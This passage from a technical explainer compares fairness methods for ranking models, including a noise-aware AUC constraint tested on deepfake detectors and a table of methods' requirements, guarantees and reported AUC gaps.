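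The tests on deepfake detection are closer to a real case of uncertain labels, since nobody can verify the gender of a generated face. To estimate γ, the researchers used CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture. They counted a label as wrong if a caption denying it fitted better than one stating it, which gave a γ of 0.02. They trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and three others. On Celeb-DF, one of the three others, the largest distance from the overall AUC was 0.073, compared with 0.141 for the best rival. The overall AUC was 0.711, compared with the rival's 0.721. A platform could estimate the error rate of its labels for posts by having people check a sample.

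### Needs, guarantees and costs

No study has run all of these methods on the same data. The last column gives the AUC and inter-group gap on the simulated data in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, where the uncorrected model had 0.92 and 0.28:

| Method | What the engineer sets | Group labels when serving users | Guarantee | AUC (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation regulariser | Nothing, or a weight | Only if the group is an input | None for the gap | 0.84 (0.04) |
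| Constraint with two players | A tolerance | Only if the group is an input | Average gap near the tolerance on training data, for simple models | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Worst-group training | Which cells count | Only if the group is an input | Small changes no longer help the worst cell; no limit on the gap | 0.86 (0.02) |
| Noise-aware constraint | γ | Only if the group is an input | No true cell more than γ above the overall AUC, if the recorded groups meet the constraint | Not tested |
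| S-shaped score adjustment | A range of functions | Yes | Intra-group AUCs unchanged | 0.91 (0.12) |
| xOrder | A weight on the gap | Yes | Order within each group unchanged; gap on the merging data close to zero if the weight is large | Not tested |

A platform that knows the group of every item can start with a score adjustment, because it is quick to fit and easy to undo. A platform that knows the groups of only a few items has to change the training and choose a tolerance that its data can support. In the earlier example of a group with 0.2% of items and a million recorded pairs, using half of the pairs leaves about 1,000 in each inter-group cell. With that many pairs, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.01 would mostly make the ranker fit noise.
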